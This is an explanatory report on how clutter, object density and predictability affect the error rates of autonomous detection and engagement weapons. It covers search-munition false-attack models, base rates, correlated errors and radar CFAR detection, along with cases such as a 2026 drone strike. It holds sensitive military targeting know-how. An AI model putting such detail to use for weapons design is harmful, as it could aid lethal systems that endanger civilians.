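# How the complexity of the operating environment affects the reliability of autonomous detection and engagement systems

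## What these systems do and what makes an environment complex

Autonomous detection and engagement systems are weapons and defences that find, classify, select and engage objects with little or no human decision about each one. To engage an object is to use force against it. Engineers at Bell Laboratories and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built the earliest automatic air defence system, the Mark 56, during the Second World War. Today's systems include naval guns that shoot down missiles, launchers that protect tanks from rockets, sentry guns, and loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to strike. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, lists at least 154 systems in which software supports some part of the targeting process. Forty-nine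 of them could engage targets without a human operator's direct involvement.

An error rate for an autonomous detection and engagement system is meaningful only for a specified operating environment. The Phalanx, an automatic gun that defends warships at close range, engages incoming missiles and fast attack boats. Its land version, the Centurion C-RAM, engages only projectiles in the air. Boulanin and Verbruggen attribute the difference mainly to the higher risk on land of hitting the wrong target or harming bystanders.

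### From signal to engagement

A sensor collects energy from a scene. A radar transmits radio pulses and records the echoes, an infrared camera records heat, and a sonar records sound. Most of the signals come from things other than targets, such as waves, trees, buildings, birds and rain, and engineers call these signals clutter. In the detection step, software declares that something of interest is present when the evidence exceeds a set level, called the threshold. The system misses a real target if its signal stays below the threshold, and it raises a false alarm if it declares a target where there is none.

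Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, and lowering it does the opposite. *Definitions and Performance Measures*, a textbook chapter on automatic target recognition, gives the extreme example of software that declares a detection at every pixel of an image. Its detection probability (correct detections divided by targets present) is 100 per cent, but the software is useless. A detection figure therefore means little without a false alarm figure, and false alarms are awkward to count. A single rock in front of a video camera can count as thirty false alarms a second or as one, depending on the testers' counting rule.

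A single echo gives an object's position at one moment. Tracking software links successive detections into the history of one object and computes its speed, heading and likely path. The software produces a wrong track when it joins detections from two different objects or links clutter into an object that does not exist. The error then affects later steps, because when a track jumps from a missile to an aircraft, the software assigns the missile's speed and label to the aircraft.

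Target recognition assigns a detected object to a class, such as tank, truck or clutter. Some image-based systems do this from a single frame, before any tracking starts. The weapons that Boulanin and Verbruggen surveyed compared sensor data with a stored library of signatures: shape and height for a tank, speed or radio emissions for a missile, sound for a submarine. Software can put a target in the wrong class, or it can accept a false target, which is a non-target object similar enough to a target to have some chance of being mistaken for one. Testers do not always agree on which objects count as false targets. In the textbook chapter's example, a military truck is a target, and detecting the equivalent civilian truck could be scored as either a correct detection or a false alarm. The scoring rule decides how a trial counts that detection, but a civilian truck that the system detects in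 actual use is still civilian.

Many missile defences also use identification friend or foe (IFF), in which an aircraft identifies itself as friendly by answering a coded radio signal. IFF can confirm only that an aircraft is friendly. One that does not reply may be an enemy, a civilian aircraft without military codes, or a friendly aircraft with a faulty transponder.

In the last step, engagement, the system ranks the objects it has classified as targets, usually by how soon each would strike, and fires. It may miss, and it may hit people or objects that the operators did not intend to attack, which is called an unintended engagement. The US definition of that term also includes unacceptable levels of collateral damage around a legitimate target.

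Any step in the chain can lose a real target, so the overall probability of success is the product of the probabilities at each step. The textbook chapter gives the probability of a single-shot kill as the product of four terms: the probability of detecting the target, the probability of hitting it, and the reliabilities of the missile and of the weapon. If each is 0.95, the product is about 0.81. An unintended engagement happens only if the wrong object gets through every step, and each step is another chance to reject it. The steps protect against this only to the extent that they are independent. An object that resembles a target in speed and path will pass every test that relies on speed and path, so adding more of these tests does not help.

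### A gun and a drone

The Phalanx selects targets by simple rules. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* fact file, this radar-guided 20-millimetre gun automatically detects, evaluates, tracks and engages anti-ship missiles, then assesses whether it has destroyed them. Boulanin and Verbruggen list three tests that its control computer applies: whether the object is getting closer, whether its predicted path ends at the ship, and whether its speed is within limits the crew can adjust. None of these tests depends on what the object looks like. A trained operator can therefore state in advance what the gun will fire at, and over open ocean few harmless objects meet all three tests. A friendly aircraft might meet them, however, and IFF is uncommon on guns of this kind.

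A drone with onboard image recognition works differently. In July 2026 a small Russian drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. According to Ukrainian commanders and forensic investigators cited in IBTimes Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, operators sent the drone towards the station, and its software then selected the precise target, most likely propane tanks. Investigators recovered a commercial Nvidia computer module and readable object-recognition software from the wreckage (Katola, 2026, *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*). Developers typically train such software on thousands of images of broad categories such as "military truck" or "person". In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, the Ukrainian military analyst Oleksii Hetman says such software compares camera images with examples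 loaded beforehand and does not understand the situation as an operator would.

How common such drones are depends on the definition. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that automatic target recognition is already routine in Ukraine. It also reports that nobody has fielded a drone that runs a whole mission from a stated goal, though Russia's V2U comes closest.

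The drone's software can handle scenes that would defeat the gun's three tests, but its behaviour is harder to predict. Scharre (2016) writes in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that a more complex system can handle a wider range of situations, but that even well-trained operators find it harder to predict what it will do in any one of them. Learned image recognition makes prediction harder still because its mistakes do not resemble human ones. Scharre cites a 2015 experiment by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune in which image networks labelled patterns resembling static as animals or other objects with more than 99.6 per cent confidence.

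### Clutter, object density and predictability

An environment can be complex in several ways. Boulanin and Verbruggen, who draw on a standard artificial intelligence textbook, ask among other things whether sensors can observe the whole environment, whether it is structured, cluttered or changing, and whether an opponent is trying to defeat the system. Three properties need to be considered separately when assessing reliability.

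Clutter is everything in the scene that returns a signal and is not a target, and it mainly affects detection and recognition. It depends on the sensor as well as the place, since a sun-warmed patch of ground may confuse an infrared camera but not a radar. Nobody has found a satisfactory way to measure clutter, and *Definitions and Performance Measures* explains why the attempts are circular. If a recogniser does badly on a set of images, its developers conclude that the clutter was heavy, but another recogniser that uses different features may do well on the same images, which would suggest that the clutter was light. An algorithm that could measure clutter properly would have to distinguish it from targets, which is the problem recognisers are built to solve. "High clutter" in a test report is therefore often an expert's opinion, and clutter levels in different reports are only roughly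 comparable.

Object density is the number of objects, whether friendly, civilian or hostile, in the space the system watches. A clear sky over a wartime air base has almost no clutter but may hold dozens of aircraft. Radar detects them easily, but the system can still confuse their tracks or misidentify them, as happened when American Patriot missile batteries shot down allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Density also makes mistakes more dangerous, because a stray shot is more likely to hit something.

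Predictability is how well people can foresee the conditions the system will meet once they switch it on. Boulanin and Verbruggen give the example of driverless vehicles, which engineers can make work inside a factory or on airport tarmac because they can map such places beforehand. In a city centre, no model captures every combination of events, and there is always a risk of a "corner case" that the programmers left out. An enemy with jammers and decoys deliberately lowers predictability. The 2012 US directive on autonomous weapons, which FAS (the Federation of American Scientists) quotes, listed both such countermeasures and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the causes of failure.

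These properties vary independently. A surveyed forest range with nobody on it has heavy clutter, few moving objects and high predictability. The approaches to a busy airport in peacetime are crowded, but published flight plans make them predictable. Open ocean in the first hours of a war may have almost no clutter or traffic, but no one can be sure what will appear. Boulanin and Verbruggen rank air and sea as simpler than land because they contain few obstacles. That ranking is right for navigation, but a crowded sky can be harder than an empty plain for a weapon that has to tell one aircraft from another.

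A system can also behave unpredictably in a predictable environment. Eight American F-22 fighters suffered a total computer failure as they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. The line's location was well known, but Scharre notes that testing had not revealed how the software would react to crossing it.

### Reliability and safety

Reliability differs from safety because it measures only how often a system errs, not how much harm results. Software that mistakes boulders for tanks once an hour is unreliable, but over empty desert it wastes ammunition without hurting anyone. The Zaporizhzhia strike may be an example of reliable software causing harm. The investigators think the drone's developers probably trained it to find propane tanks, in which case its recognition software worked as intended in a strike that killed three civilians.

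Scharre brings the two together in a definition of risk. The probability of failure is the likelihood that the system will behave contrary to its operators' intentions "in a particular environment". The consequence of failure is the damage it could do in that environment before a person corrects it or it stops operating. As a product:

*risk = probability of failure in this environment × damage done before correction*

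The operating environment affects both how likely a failure is and how much harm it does. Scharre illustrates the effect on harm by comparing a driverless car on a closed track with one in crowded city streets. The car's inherent hazard, meaning the potential consequence of doing its task wrongly, is far greater in the streets because there are pedestrians to hit. The streets also present more situations that the designers did not foresee, so failure is more likely too. If moving to a harder environment makes failures ten times as likely and each one ten times as harmful, the risk rises a hundredfold.

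Scharre also uses the term damage potential for the amount of damage a failing system could do before an operator could correct it. It grows with the inherent hazard, the delay before correction, the speed of engagements, the ammunition on board and the area the weapon can reach. Much of the delay depends on the type of human control. With a human *in* the loop, the machine waits for approval before it continues. With a human *on* the loop, it continues unless a supervisor halts it. With the human *out of* the loop, nobody can observe and intervene in time. Close-in guns such as the Phalanx normally work with a supervisor on the loop, whereas the drones recovered around Zaporizhzhia had no communication antennas.

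A supervisor who fails to stop the first wrong engagement may still prevent later ones, but only if there is enough time to react. Scharre calls a steering wheel "merely the illusion of control" for an inattentive driver in a driverless car at highway speed in dense traffic. This bears on current policy because NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story from June 2026, describes revised US doctrine that envisions AI initiating actions under human monitoring. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

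How long and how widely a weapon searches can affect its risk of attacking the wrong target, even if its sensor stays the same. The HARM, an anti-radar missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that its operator has already located. The Harpy, an anti-radar loitering munition, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. Scharre supposes that both carry the same seeker, with a flaw that makes it mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars. The Harpy would be more likely to attack such an object, because it has over thirty times as long to come across one and far more ground to cover.

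American policy has the same two-part structure. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) aims to minimise "the probability and consequences of failures", partly by limiting the time and area of each engagement. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to that policy within 90 days.

Scharre's definition organises the problem but supplies no numbers, and Scharre doubts that designers can accurately predict how often a complex system will fail. The evidence has to come from several kinds of source. Probability theory shows how the number of wrong attacks rises with the density of false targets, provided someone has measured that density and the error rate. Sensor theory explains why clutter and crowding raise the error rate, but it relies on simplified assumptions about both. Recognition tests measure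 the error rate directly, for scenes like those in the test set. Accident inquiries reconstruct real failures in detail, but investigators open them only after a disaster and so learn little about uneventful operation. Combat reports cover the newest weapons, but they come largely from one side of a war and are often based on wreckage. Trial statistics can set an upper limit on the error rate in the environment of the trial. Military and legal experts have to judge environments where nobody has run a trial, and they can do so only by extrapolating from the other evidence.

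## Probability theory: why the same error rate gives different results in different places

The chance that a search weapon attacks the wrong object depends on how often it mistakes a non-target for a target and how many non-targets it encounters. Engineers at the US Air Force Institute of Technology worked out this relation for small munitions that fly over an area looking for vehicles and dive on the first object they classify as a target. *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis* (Jacques, 2002) sets out the basic model.

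### The search model

In the model, false targets lie at random over the search area. Their average number per square kilometre is the false target density, written η (eta). Each time the munition meets a false target, it attacks with probability *p*. Multiplying the two gives the false target attack rate, α (alpha):

*α = η × p*

If there are ten false targets per square kilometre and the munition attacks one in every hundred it meets, α is 0.1, or one false attack for every ten square kilometres searched. The probability *p* describes the sensor and its software, while the density η describes the place and the kind of target the munition is looking for.

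The chance of searching a whole area *A* without a false attack is exp(−αA). This comes from dividing the area into many tiny patches, in each of which the chance of a false attack is α times the patch's size, and multiplying together the chances of no false attack in each patch. The quantity αA is the number of false targets the munition would report on average if it searched the whole area and never dived. When αA equals 1, the chance of a search with no false attack is about 37 per cent.

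A munition of this kind destroys itself in its first attack, so it can reach a real target only if it has attacked nothing earlier on its path. Jacques assumes a single target that is equally likely to be anywhere in the area. If the target is near the start of the path, few false targets come before it, and if it is near the end, almost all of them do. Averaging over every possible position gives the chance of reaching the target first:

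*(1 − exp(−αA)) / (αA)*

Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005), in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, derive the chance of a false attack. A flight can end in an attack on the target, an attack on a false target, or no attack. The probability of attacking the target is the chance of reaching it first multiplied by *r*, the chance of recognising it correctly. For the flight to end with no attack, the munition must fail to recognise the target and also get through the whole area without a false attack. Whatever probability remains belongs to false attacks:

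*P(false attack) = 1 − P(target attack) − (1 − r) × exp(−αA)*

### A desert and a road junction

An example with invented numbers shows how much the place matters. Suppose a munition searches 50 square kilometres, the area Jacques uses. This is realistic, since a programme slide on the FAS website lists 50 square kilometres per munition as a goal for LOCAAS, a small American search munition. The slide also lists a "low false target attack rate", without a number. Suppose also that the munition recognises a real target 80 per cent of the time and attacks 1 per cent of the false targets it meets.

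In open desert there might be one false target per ten square kilometres, or five in the whole area, which makes αA 0.05. The munition then has a 97.5 per cent chance of reaching the real target without first attacking a false one, and so a 78 per cent chance of attacking the real target. It attacks nothing in 19 per cent of flights and a false target in the remaining 3 per cent.

There might be ten false targets per square kilometre around a busy junction, or 500 in all, and αA is 5. The chance of reaching the real target before attacking a false one falls to 20 per cent, and the chance of attacking the real target falls to 16 per cent. Almost no flight ends without an attack, so about 84 per cent end in an attack on a false target.

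| False targets per square km | False targets in the area | Attacks the target | Attacks a false target | Attacks nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 78% | 3% | 19% |
| 1 | 50 | 63% | 25% | 12% |
| 10 | 500 | 16% | 84% | 0.1% |

The munition is the same in every row. Its manufacturer could truthfully advertise that it rejects 99 per cent of false targets, but a buyer who knew only that figure could not tell whether the risk was 3 per cent or 84 per cent.

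The density rises a hundredfold between the first row and the last, but the risk rises only about 28 times, because a munition that destroys itself can make only one mistake. An aircraft with plenty of ammunition would make 0.05 false attacks on average over the desert and 5 around the junction, a full hundredfold difference. The real target also lowers the risk, since the munition may hit it before it meets a false target. If the intelligence is wrong and the area contains no real target, the chance of a false attack is 5 per cent in the desert and more than 99 per cent at the junction.

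Jacques draws a similar contrast without numbers, noting that the false target attack rate will be significantly lower for a Scud missile launcher in the desert than for a command van around a highway intersection. Both the place and the target differ here. Few civilian vehicles resemble a Scud launcher, which is a very large truck carrying a long missile, whereas a command van looks much like other vans. The same intersection could therefore have a high false target density for a munition that searches for vans and a density near zero for one that searches for launchers, so estimating η requires knowing the munition's intended target as well as the terrain.

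Real places contain several kinds of false target, so Jacques multiplies the density of each kind by its probability of drawing an attack and adds the results. Suppose an area has ten cars per square kilometre, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of drawing an attack, and one heavy truck per five square kilometres, each with a 20 per cent chance. The cars contribute 0.01 expected false attacks per square kilometre and the trucks 0.04, so the trucks account for four-fifths of the total, which a traffic count alone would not show.

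The model treats all false targets alike, regardless of how much harm attacking them would do. Kish (2005), in *Establishment of a System Operating Characteristic for Autonomous Wide Area Search Vehicles*, counts non-combatants, decoys and objects of little strategic value all as false targets, though the dissertation opens with imagined headlines about an autonomous vehicle destroying a school bus. A 3 per cent chance of a false attack could mean a 3 per cent chance of hitting a plywood decoy or of hitting a bus. Estimating harm requires a separate density for each kind of object, which is partly why Jacques recommends dividing false targets into types.

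### The threshold trade-off

An obvious way to reduce false recognitions in a crowded area is to raise the recognition threshold, but the system then misses more targets. Kish and colleagues calculate this tradeoff for an area with one target and an expected 25 false targets, using an assumed curve that relates correct recognitions to false ones.

With the fixed threshold that gives the best chance of attacking the target, the munition recognises 72 per cent of real targets and attacks about 2.5 per cent of the false ones it meets. It then attacks the target in 53.5 per cent of flights and a false target in 31.8 per cent. If planners cap the chance of a false attack at 20 per cent, the munition recognises only 56 per cent of real targets at the best threshold and attacks the target in 48.3 per cent of flights. The cap removes more than a third of the false attacks and lowers the chance of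 attacking the target by about five percentage points. The share of flights that end without an attack rises from about 15 per cent to about 32 per cent.

Lowering the threshold can make a munition less likely to hit its real target, because it may destroy itself on a false target first. On the same assumed curve, a munition set to recognise 90 per cent of targets would also attack about 8 per cent of the false targets it met. The formulas then give a 38 per cent chance of attacking the real target and a 61 per cent chance of attacking a false one.

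In other settings the cap greatly reduces the chance of attacking the real target. Kish and colleagues also consider a target whose position is roughly known, with the munition searching outwards from the most likely point over a large circle that holds about 390 false targets. Without a cap, the best fixed threshold gives a 61.5 per cent chance of attacking the target and a 38.5 per cent chance of a false attack. Capping false attacks at 20 per cent cuts the chance of attacking the target to 5.7 per cent. The drop is so large because a fixed threshold has to be strict enough for the entire search, even though the target is almost certain to be in the inner 16 per cent of the circle and most of the false targets are further out. If the munition can stop searching beyond some distance, much of the loss disappears. This gives a mathematical reason for the limits on area in American policy,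 since a smaller search area contains fewer false targets and the munition can still recognise real ones just as well.

Sometimes no setting meets a commander's requirements. In a worked example by Kish, the commander wants more than a 50 per cent chance of attacking a target and less than a 30 per cent chance of attacking any false target. The calculations cover vehicles with one, two, three and five warheads, and none can meet both conditions in that area. The commander has to accept more risk or less effectiveness, or use something else.

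Mathematics cannot determine which risk is acceptable. A calculation that only maximises attacks on the target treats a false attack as a wasted munition and ignores the harm to anyone in the vehicle. The calculation accounts for that harm only through the cap on false attacks, which people have to choose.

### Why most declarations can be wrong

The number of real targets also matters. In another scenario from Kish and colleagues, the area holds an expected 50 false targets and five real ones. The best fixed threshold gives a 79.3 per cent chance of attacking a real target and a 16.1 per cent chance of attacking a false one. The risk of a false attack is half that in the case with 25 false targets, despite twice as many false targets, because the munition usually meets and recognises a real target first.

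The base rate is the share of real targets among all the objects a system examines. It largely determines how far anyone can trust a declaration that something is a target. Suppose the munition from the desert example only reports targets and keeps flying. Over the desert it makes, on average, 0.8 correct declarations and 0.05 false ones, so 94 per cent of its declarations are correct. Around the junction it makes 0.8 correct declarations and 5 false ones, so only 14 per cent are correct.

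By contrast, the software's overall accuracy, the share of all objects it judges correctly, rises from about 96 per cent in the desert to about 99 per cent at the junction, because nearly everything at the junction is a non-target and the software correctly rejects nearly all of it. Accuracy can therefore improve while the declarations become much less reliable. According to *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025), the reliability of systems that screen large populations declines once the expected number of false flags is comparable to that of true flags, and collapses when false flags far outnumber true ones.

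The same arithmetic applies to telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones. *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration* (Ralston, 1999), a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, combines four sources of identification: an IFF system, automatic recognition of aircraft that do not cooperate, visual observation and a shared data network. The performance figures are invented. Under those figures, the strongest possible evidence that an aircraft is hostile is no IFF reply together with a "hostile" indication from each of the other three sources. A hostile aircraft is 270 times as likely as a friendly one to produce that combination.

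The probability that an aircraft with all four indications against it is hostile also depends on how many friendly aircraft are in the sky for every hostile one. With nine friendly aircraft for each hostile one, the probability is about 97 per cent. With 99, it is 73 per cent. At the 4,000-to-1 ratio that Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports for the first month of the 2003 Iraq war, it would be about 6 per cent.

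Ralston then works out which declarations minimise the total expected penalty for errors, assuming that attacking a friend carries the largest penalty. When 90 per cent of aircraft are friendly, the evidence must favour "hostile" by 81 to 1 before the system should declare it. Only about 13 per cent of hostile aircraft produce evidence that strong, along with 0.06 per cent of friendly ones. When 99 per cent are friendly, the required ratio rises to 891 to 1. No combination of indications from the same sensors can reach it, so the rule with the lowest expected penalty is never to declare any aircraft hostile. Ralston notes that the second case could arise after several days of a successful air campaign, so a rule suited to the first day of a war may be wrong by the end of the first week.

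Researchers can rarely check this effect directly, because they seldom know which detections were false. In *Prevalence Determines Precision*, Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) were able to check it using software that scans share-index prices for the jumps that follow official economic announcements. They compared the software's detections with the official record. On a list of dates that all had announcements, every detection was correct. Where 82 per cent of the dates had one, 91 per cent of detections were correct, and where about 10 per cent did, 18.3 per cent were correct. The average from the first two lists would have suggested 95.5 per cent for the third, whereas the base rate formula predicted 17.7 per cent.

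The study covers one detector and one financial instrument, so it provides no evidence about the error rates of weapons, but its lesson about testing also applies to them. If nearly every object in a trial is a real target, nearly every declaration will be correct no matter how badly the system handles false targets. A trial on a range stocked mainly with tanks therefore provides very little evidence of how often a munition would attack a bus.

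Base rates can also change which of two systems is the better choice. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares a single detector of AI-generated images with a combination of several. If one image in a hundred is AI-generated, 57 per cent of the single detector's alerts are correct, compared with 13 per cent for the combination, whose false positive rate is 9.4 times higher.

A low share of correct alerts is sometimes acceptable, depending on what follows each alert. Most fire alarms are false, as Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* points out, but they cause little inconvenience and occasionally save lives. If only 14 per cent of a system's alerts are correct, it may still help an analyst who has time to examine each one. A munition that dives on every target it declares would also attack the 86 per cent that are false, up to the number of warheads it carries.

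### Clusters and unknown densities

Jacques checked the formulas against computer simulations of two munitions searching for one target, and the results agreed to within 5.5 per cent. This confirms the algebra, but it does not show whether false targets are scattered in practice as the formulas assume, because the simulations used nearly the same assumption.

False targets tend to cluster. Vehicles gather on roads, in car parks and around markets, and the land between may be empty. Suppose nine in ten search areas in a region are like the desert example and one in ten is like the junction. The average density is about 1.1 false targets per square kilometre, and putting that average into the model gives a 27 per cent chance of a false attack on every flight. The true average over many flights is 11 per cent, because most flights cross areas like the desert example, but a flight over the junction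 still has an 84 per cent chance of a false attack. Using the region's average density therefore overstates the risk of a typical flight and badly understates the risk of flights over crowded areas.

The regional average is also misleading if targets and false targets occur in the same places. Jacques assumes that the target is equally likely to be anywhere, but a command van needs roads, and its crew may deliberately park it among other vehicles. Operators will then send munitions to the junction far more often than they would if targets were spread evenly across the region, so the average is too optimistic overall.

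Kish deals with part of this by dividing the search area into sections with different densities, but someone has to know those densities. The dissertation takes them from intelligence on the enemy's order of battle, meaning its forces and how they are organised. Such intelligence might cover decoys and military trucks, but there is no obvious reason for it to include delivery vans or school buses, whose numbers change with the hour and the day of the week. Leaving out such vehicles always makes the estimated density too low. At low densities, the chance of a false attack rises almost in proportion to the number of false targets. If the desert holds ten times as many as planners believed, the chance is 25 per cent instead of 3.

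The attack probability *p* is uncertain too. Jacques suggests estimating it from captive flights, in which an aircraft carries the sensor over an area and records what the munition would have attacked. These flights can measure the false target attack rate directly, but only for the terrain flown over and the target in question. They also need to cover a lot of ground, because at the desert rate in the example the sensor would make one false declaration per 1,000 square kilometres on average. In *Automatic Target Recognition*, Schachter (2020) advises treating all measured performance as a "ballpark" prediction of performance in combat.

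The worked example holds *p* constant to isolate the effect of density. In practice, *p* may also be higher where η is higher, because background signals can cause false alarms. The difference between the desert and the junction could then be larger than in the table.

### Identical systems make the same mistakes

The formulas also assume that errors are independent from one encounter to the next, which is seldom true. Jacques gives an example with three types of false target, which the munition attacks 5, 10 and 20 per cent of the time respectively. In the mix Jacques assumes, the average is 10 per cent. If one munition wrongly reports a false target of unknown type as a real one, the object is more likely to be of the third type, and the chance that a second munition makes the same mistake rises to 14.5 per cent. If the first munition rejects the object, the chance that the second gets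 it wrong falls to 9.5 per cent.

Correlated errors matter most when designers rely on one system to check another. Jacques models a pair of munitions that attack only if both classify an object as a target. If their errors were independent, the 10 per cent chance of a false report would fall to 1 per cent for the pair. With the correlation in the example, it falls only to 1.45 per cent. If both munitions run the same software and see the object from the same angle in the same conditions, they will reach nearly the same answer, so the second check adds almost nothing.

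Jacques's results for cooperating munitions assume full independence. In the most crowded case, with a weak warhead, the cooperating pair raises the chance of mission success from 14 to 38 per cent. This calculated gain is probably too optimistic, because both munitions fly along the same path, and Jacques says to expect a high degree of correlation between munitions that fly the same path in the same direction. Different approach angles would reduce the correlation without removing it.

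Errors can be correlated even when separate teams or models write the software. In a well-known 1980s experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, independently written programs for a simple missile-interceptor problem failed together more often than chance would predict. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a replication in which AI coding agents, using 23 different models, wrote 48 programs to the same specification, and again many failed together. It also cites a study of programming problems in which a majority vote among five programs from different models gave less than half the improvement that independent errors would have allowed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models agree with one another more than they agree with the correct answers, especially if they are large or come from the same company. None of these studies tested target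 recognition, so the size of the effect in weapons is unknown, but they give reason to doubt any safety calculation that multiplies the error rates of two recognisers without measuring how often both fail on the same object.

Economists and computer scientists call the wider problem algorithmic monoculture. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), summarising an argument that Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised in 2021, says that when many institutions use the same model, its errors are perfectly correlated across them. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) adds that the same people can be harmed repeatedly. Its examples are about loans and jobs, where an applicant whom one bank wrongly rejects gains little by trying another that uses the same model. Similarly, if one munition mistakes a person's vehicle for a rocket launcher, every other munition with the same recognition software is likely to make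 that mistake too.

In a fleet, correlation between errors changes the pattern of accidents more than their average number. If ten munitions each have the 3 per cent chance of a false attack from the desert example, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one makes a false attack is 26 per cent, and the chance that all ten do is practically zero. If their errors coincide completely, the chance of any false attack is only 3 per cent, but all ten munitions then make one. The expected number is about 0.3 in both cases. The cost goal on the FAS slide was based on a purchase of 12,000 LOCAAS munitions. In a fleet of that size, a flaw triggered by a rare kind of vehicle could go unnoticed through years of trials and then appear in many munitions during the same week of a war.

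## Sensor theory: how clutter and crowding corrupt detection and tracking

The search model treats the chance of attacking a false target as a fixed property of the munition. Sensor theory explains why the chance of error changes from place to place. Clutter creates false detections and hides real targets, and crowding leads to wrong tracks.

### Signal-to-clutter ratio

A radar divides the space it scans into cells, each covering a short span of distance and a narrow range of directions, and measures the power of the echo from each. The signal-to-clutter ratio is the power of the target's echo divided by the average power of the clutter in the same cell. If a drone's echo has 20 times the average power of the echo from the trees in its cell, the ratio is 20.

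Every radar's receiver also adds noise of its own. Engineers can measure this noise on a test bench, and it is much the same over a desert as over a harbour. A more powerful transmitter makes a target stand out better against noise but not against clutter, because the same pulse illuminates the drone and the trees, so both echoes grow in proportion.

Clutter depends on what is in the cell and on how the radar views it. Wind raises waves and moves branches, and rain produces echoes of its own. Weinberg (2017) notes in *An Introduction to Radar Sliding Window Detectors* that a change in resolution or viewing geometry can radically alter the clutter statistics of a maritime surveillance radar. An aircraft's radar may therefore receive different clutter from the same stretch of water when the aircraft changes height.

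Motion can help separate a target from its background. A moving object shifts the frequency of its echo (the Doppler effect), and a filter can remove echoes with little or no shift. This works well for fast aircraft but badly for anything slow. *Phase-Space Function Recovery for Moving Target Imaging in SAR by Convex Optimization* (Thammakhoune, Yonel and colleagues, 2021) discusses the same problem for airborne radars that look for moving vehicles. Many existing methods need a fairly high signal-to-clutter ratio, and some adaptive filters also need target-free samples of the background, which are hard to obtain when the targets' motion is unknown. In the paper's own model, a vehicle that stays within one resolution cell throughout the observation counts as part of the stationary background.

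### Fixed thresholds

The simplest detector applies one fixed power threshold, *T*, to every cell. In the standard model for low-resolution radar, each cell contains many small reflectors whose echoes combine at random, and the clutter power follows an exponential distribution with mean μ (mu). The probability of a false alarm in one cell is then:

*P(false alarm) = exp(−T/μ)*

For a false alarm probability of one in a million, the threshold has to be about 13.8 times the mean clutter power. If the mean doubles and the threshold stays the same, the probability rises to one in a thousand. A radar that tests a million cells per scan would go from one false alarm to a thousand. If the mean rises tenfold, about a quarter of all cells produce a false alarm.

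Raising the threshold in step with the clutter restores the false alarm rate but makes the radar miss more targets. Suppose the target's echo fluctuates at random in the same way as the clutter and averages 100 times the clutter power. With the threshold set for one false alarm in a million, the radar detects the target 87 per cent of the time. If the clutter becomes ten times stronger and the threshold rises with it, the echo averages only 10 times the clutter power, and the radar detects the target 28 per cent of the time at the same false alarm rate.

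### Adaptive thresholds and where they fail

Since the 1960s, engineers have dealt with changing clutter by using constant false alarm rate (CFAR) detection, which sets the radar's detection threshold from the power in surrounding cells. For each cell under test, the software averages the power in a window of cells on either side, multiplies the average by a fixed factor and compares the result with the power in the cell. It leaves out the nearest few cells, called guard cells, so that a target's own echo does not spill into the average and raise the threshold.

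As long as the clutter is exponential and has the same mean throughout the window, the false alarm rate does not depend on that mean. Adapting the threshold slightly lowers the chance of detection, because an average of a few dozen cells is only an estimate of the mean. Weinberg's examples use a window of 32 cells and a design rate of one false alarm in 10,000. For these values, the formulas give a threshold of 10.7 times the measured average, compared with 9.2 times the true mean if it were known exactly. For a target with a signal-to-clutter ratio of 20, the chance of detection is 60 per cent instead of 64.

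Infrared systems apply the same principle to images. Schachter recommends comparing an object with the statistics of a nearby region instead of the whole image, and making the region wider than it is high because the background varies with range. Local comparisons still depend on assumptions about the target. One simple test subtracts the average brightness of the surroundings from that of the object. It performed well in Schachter's trials but would have ranked lower if the test images had included more cold vehicles against warm ground.

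The method fails near a boundary between two kinds of clutter, such as a coastline or a tree line, causing false alarms on the side with stronger clutter and missed targets on the other. Suppose the clutter on one side is ten times as strong as on the other, and the cell under test lies just inside the stronger side. Half the window then covers weak clutter, which lowers the average and makes the threshold too low. With Weinberg's settings, the false alarm probability rises from the design rate of one in 10,000 to about 60 in 10,000. Just across the boundary, the strong clutter in the window makes the threshold too high. The target that the radar would detect 60 per cent of the time in uniform clutter is now detected about 7 per cent of the time.

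A second object close to the first causes a different failure, called masking. If the second object falls inside the window, its echo raises the average and may hide the first. A large ship may hide a small boat beside it in this way, even on a calm sea. For the same target with a ratio of 20, the chance of detection falls from 60 to about 24 per cent when an object with a ratio of 100 occupies one of the 32 cells, and to about 4 per cent when that object's ratio is 1,000. Masking makes object density a problem for detection as well as tracking.

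Designers can reduce masking by ranking the cells in the window by power and basing the threshold on one of them instead of the average. In one of Weinberg's examples, the threshold is based on the second-strongest of the 32 cells, so a single strong object has little effect on it. Detection suffers less than with the averaging detector when a strong second object is present, but the ranking detector finds slightly fewer targets when there is none. Two strong neighbouring objects would still cause masking, so the designer has to decide in advance how many to allow for. Ranking also doesn't solve the boundary problem, since Weinberg found that both detectors controlled false alarms there in much the same way.

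Engineers are still working on these failures. *CT-CFAR A Robust CFAR Detector Based on CLEAN and Truncated Statistics* (2025) proposes a detector for scenes in which energy from strong echoes leaks into other cells and contaminates the background estimate.

### Sea spikes

The exponential model worked for the sea when radars had coarse resolution, because each cell covered many waves and their echoes averaged out. A modern high-resolution radar has cells so small that one may contain a breaking wave at one moment and smooth water at the next. Most echoes are then weak, but a few, which engineers call spikes, are very strong.

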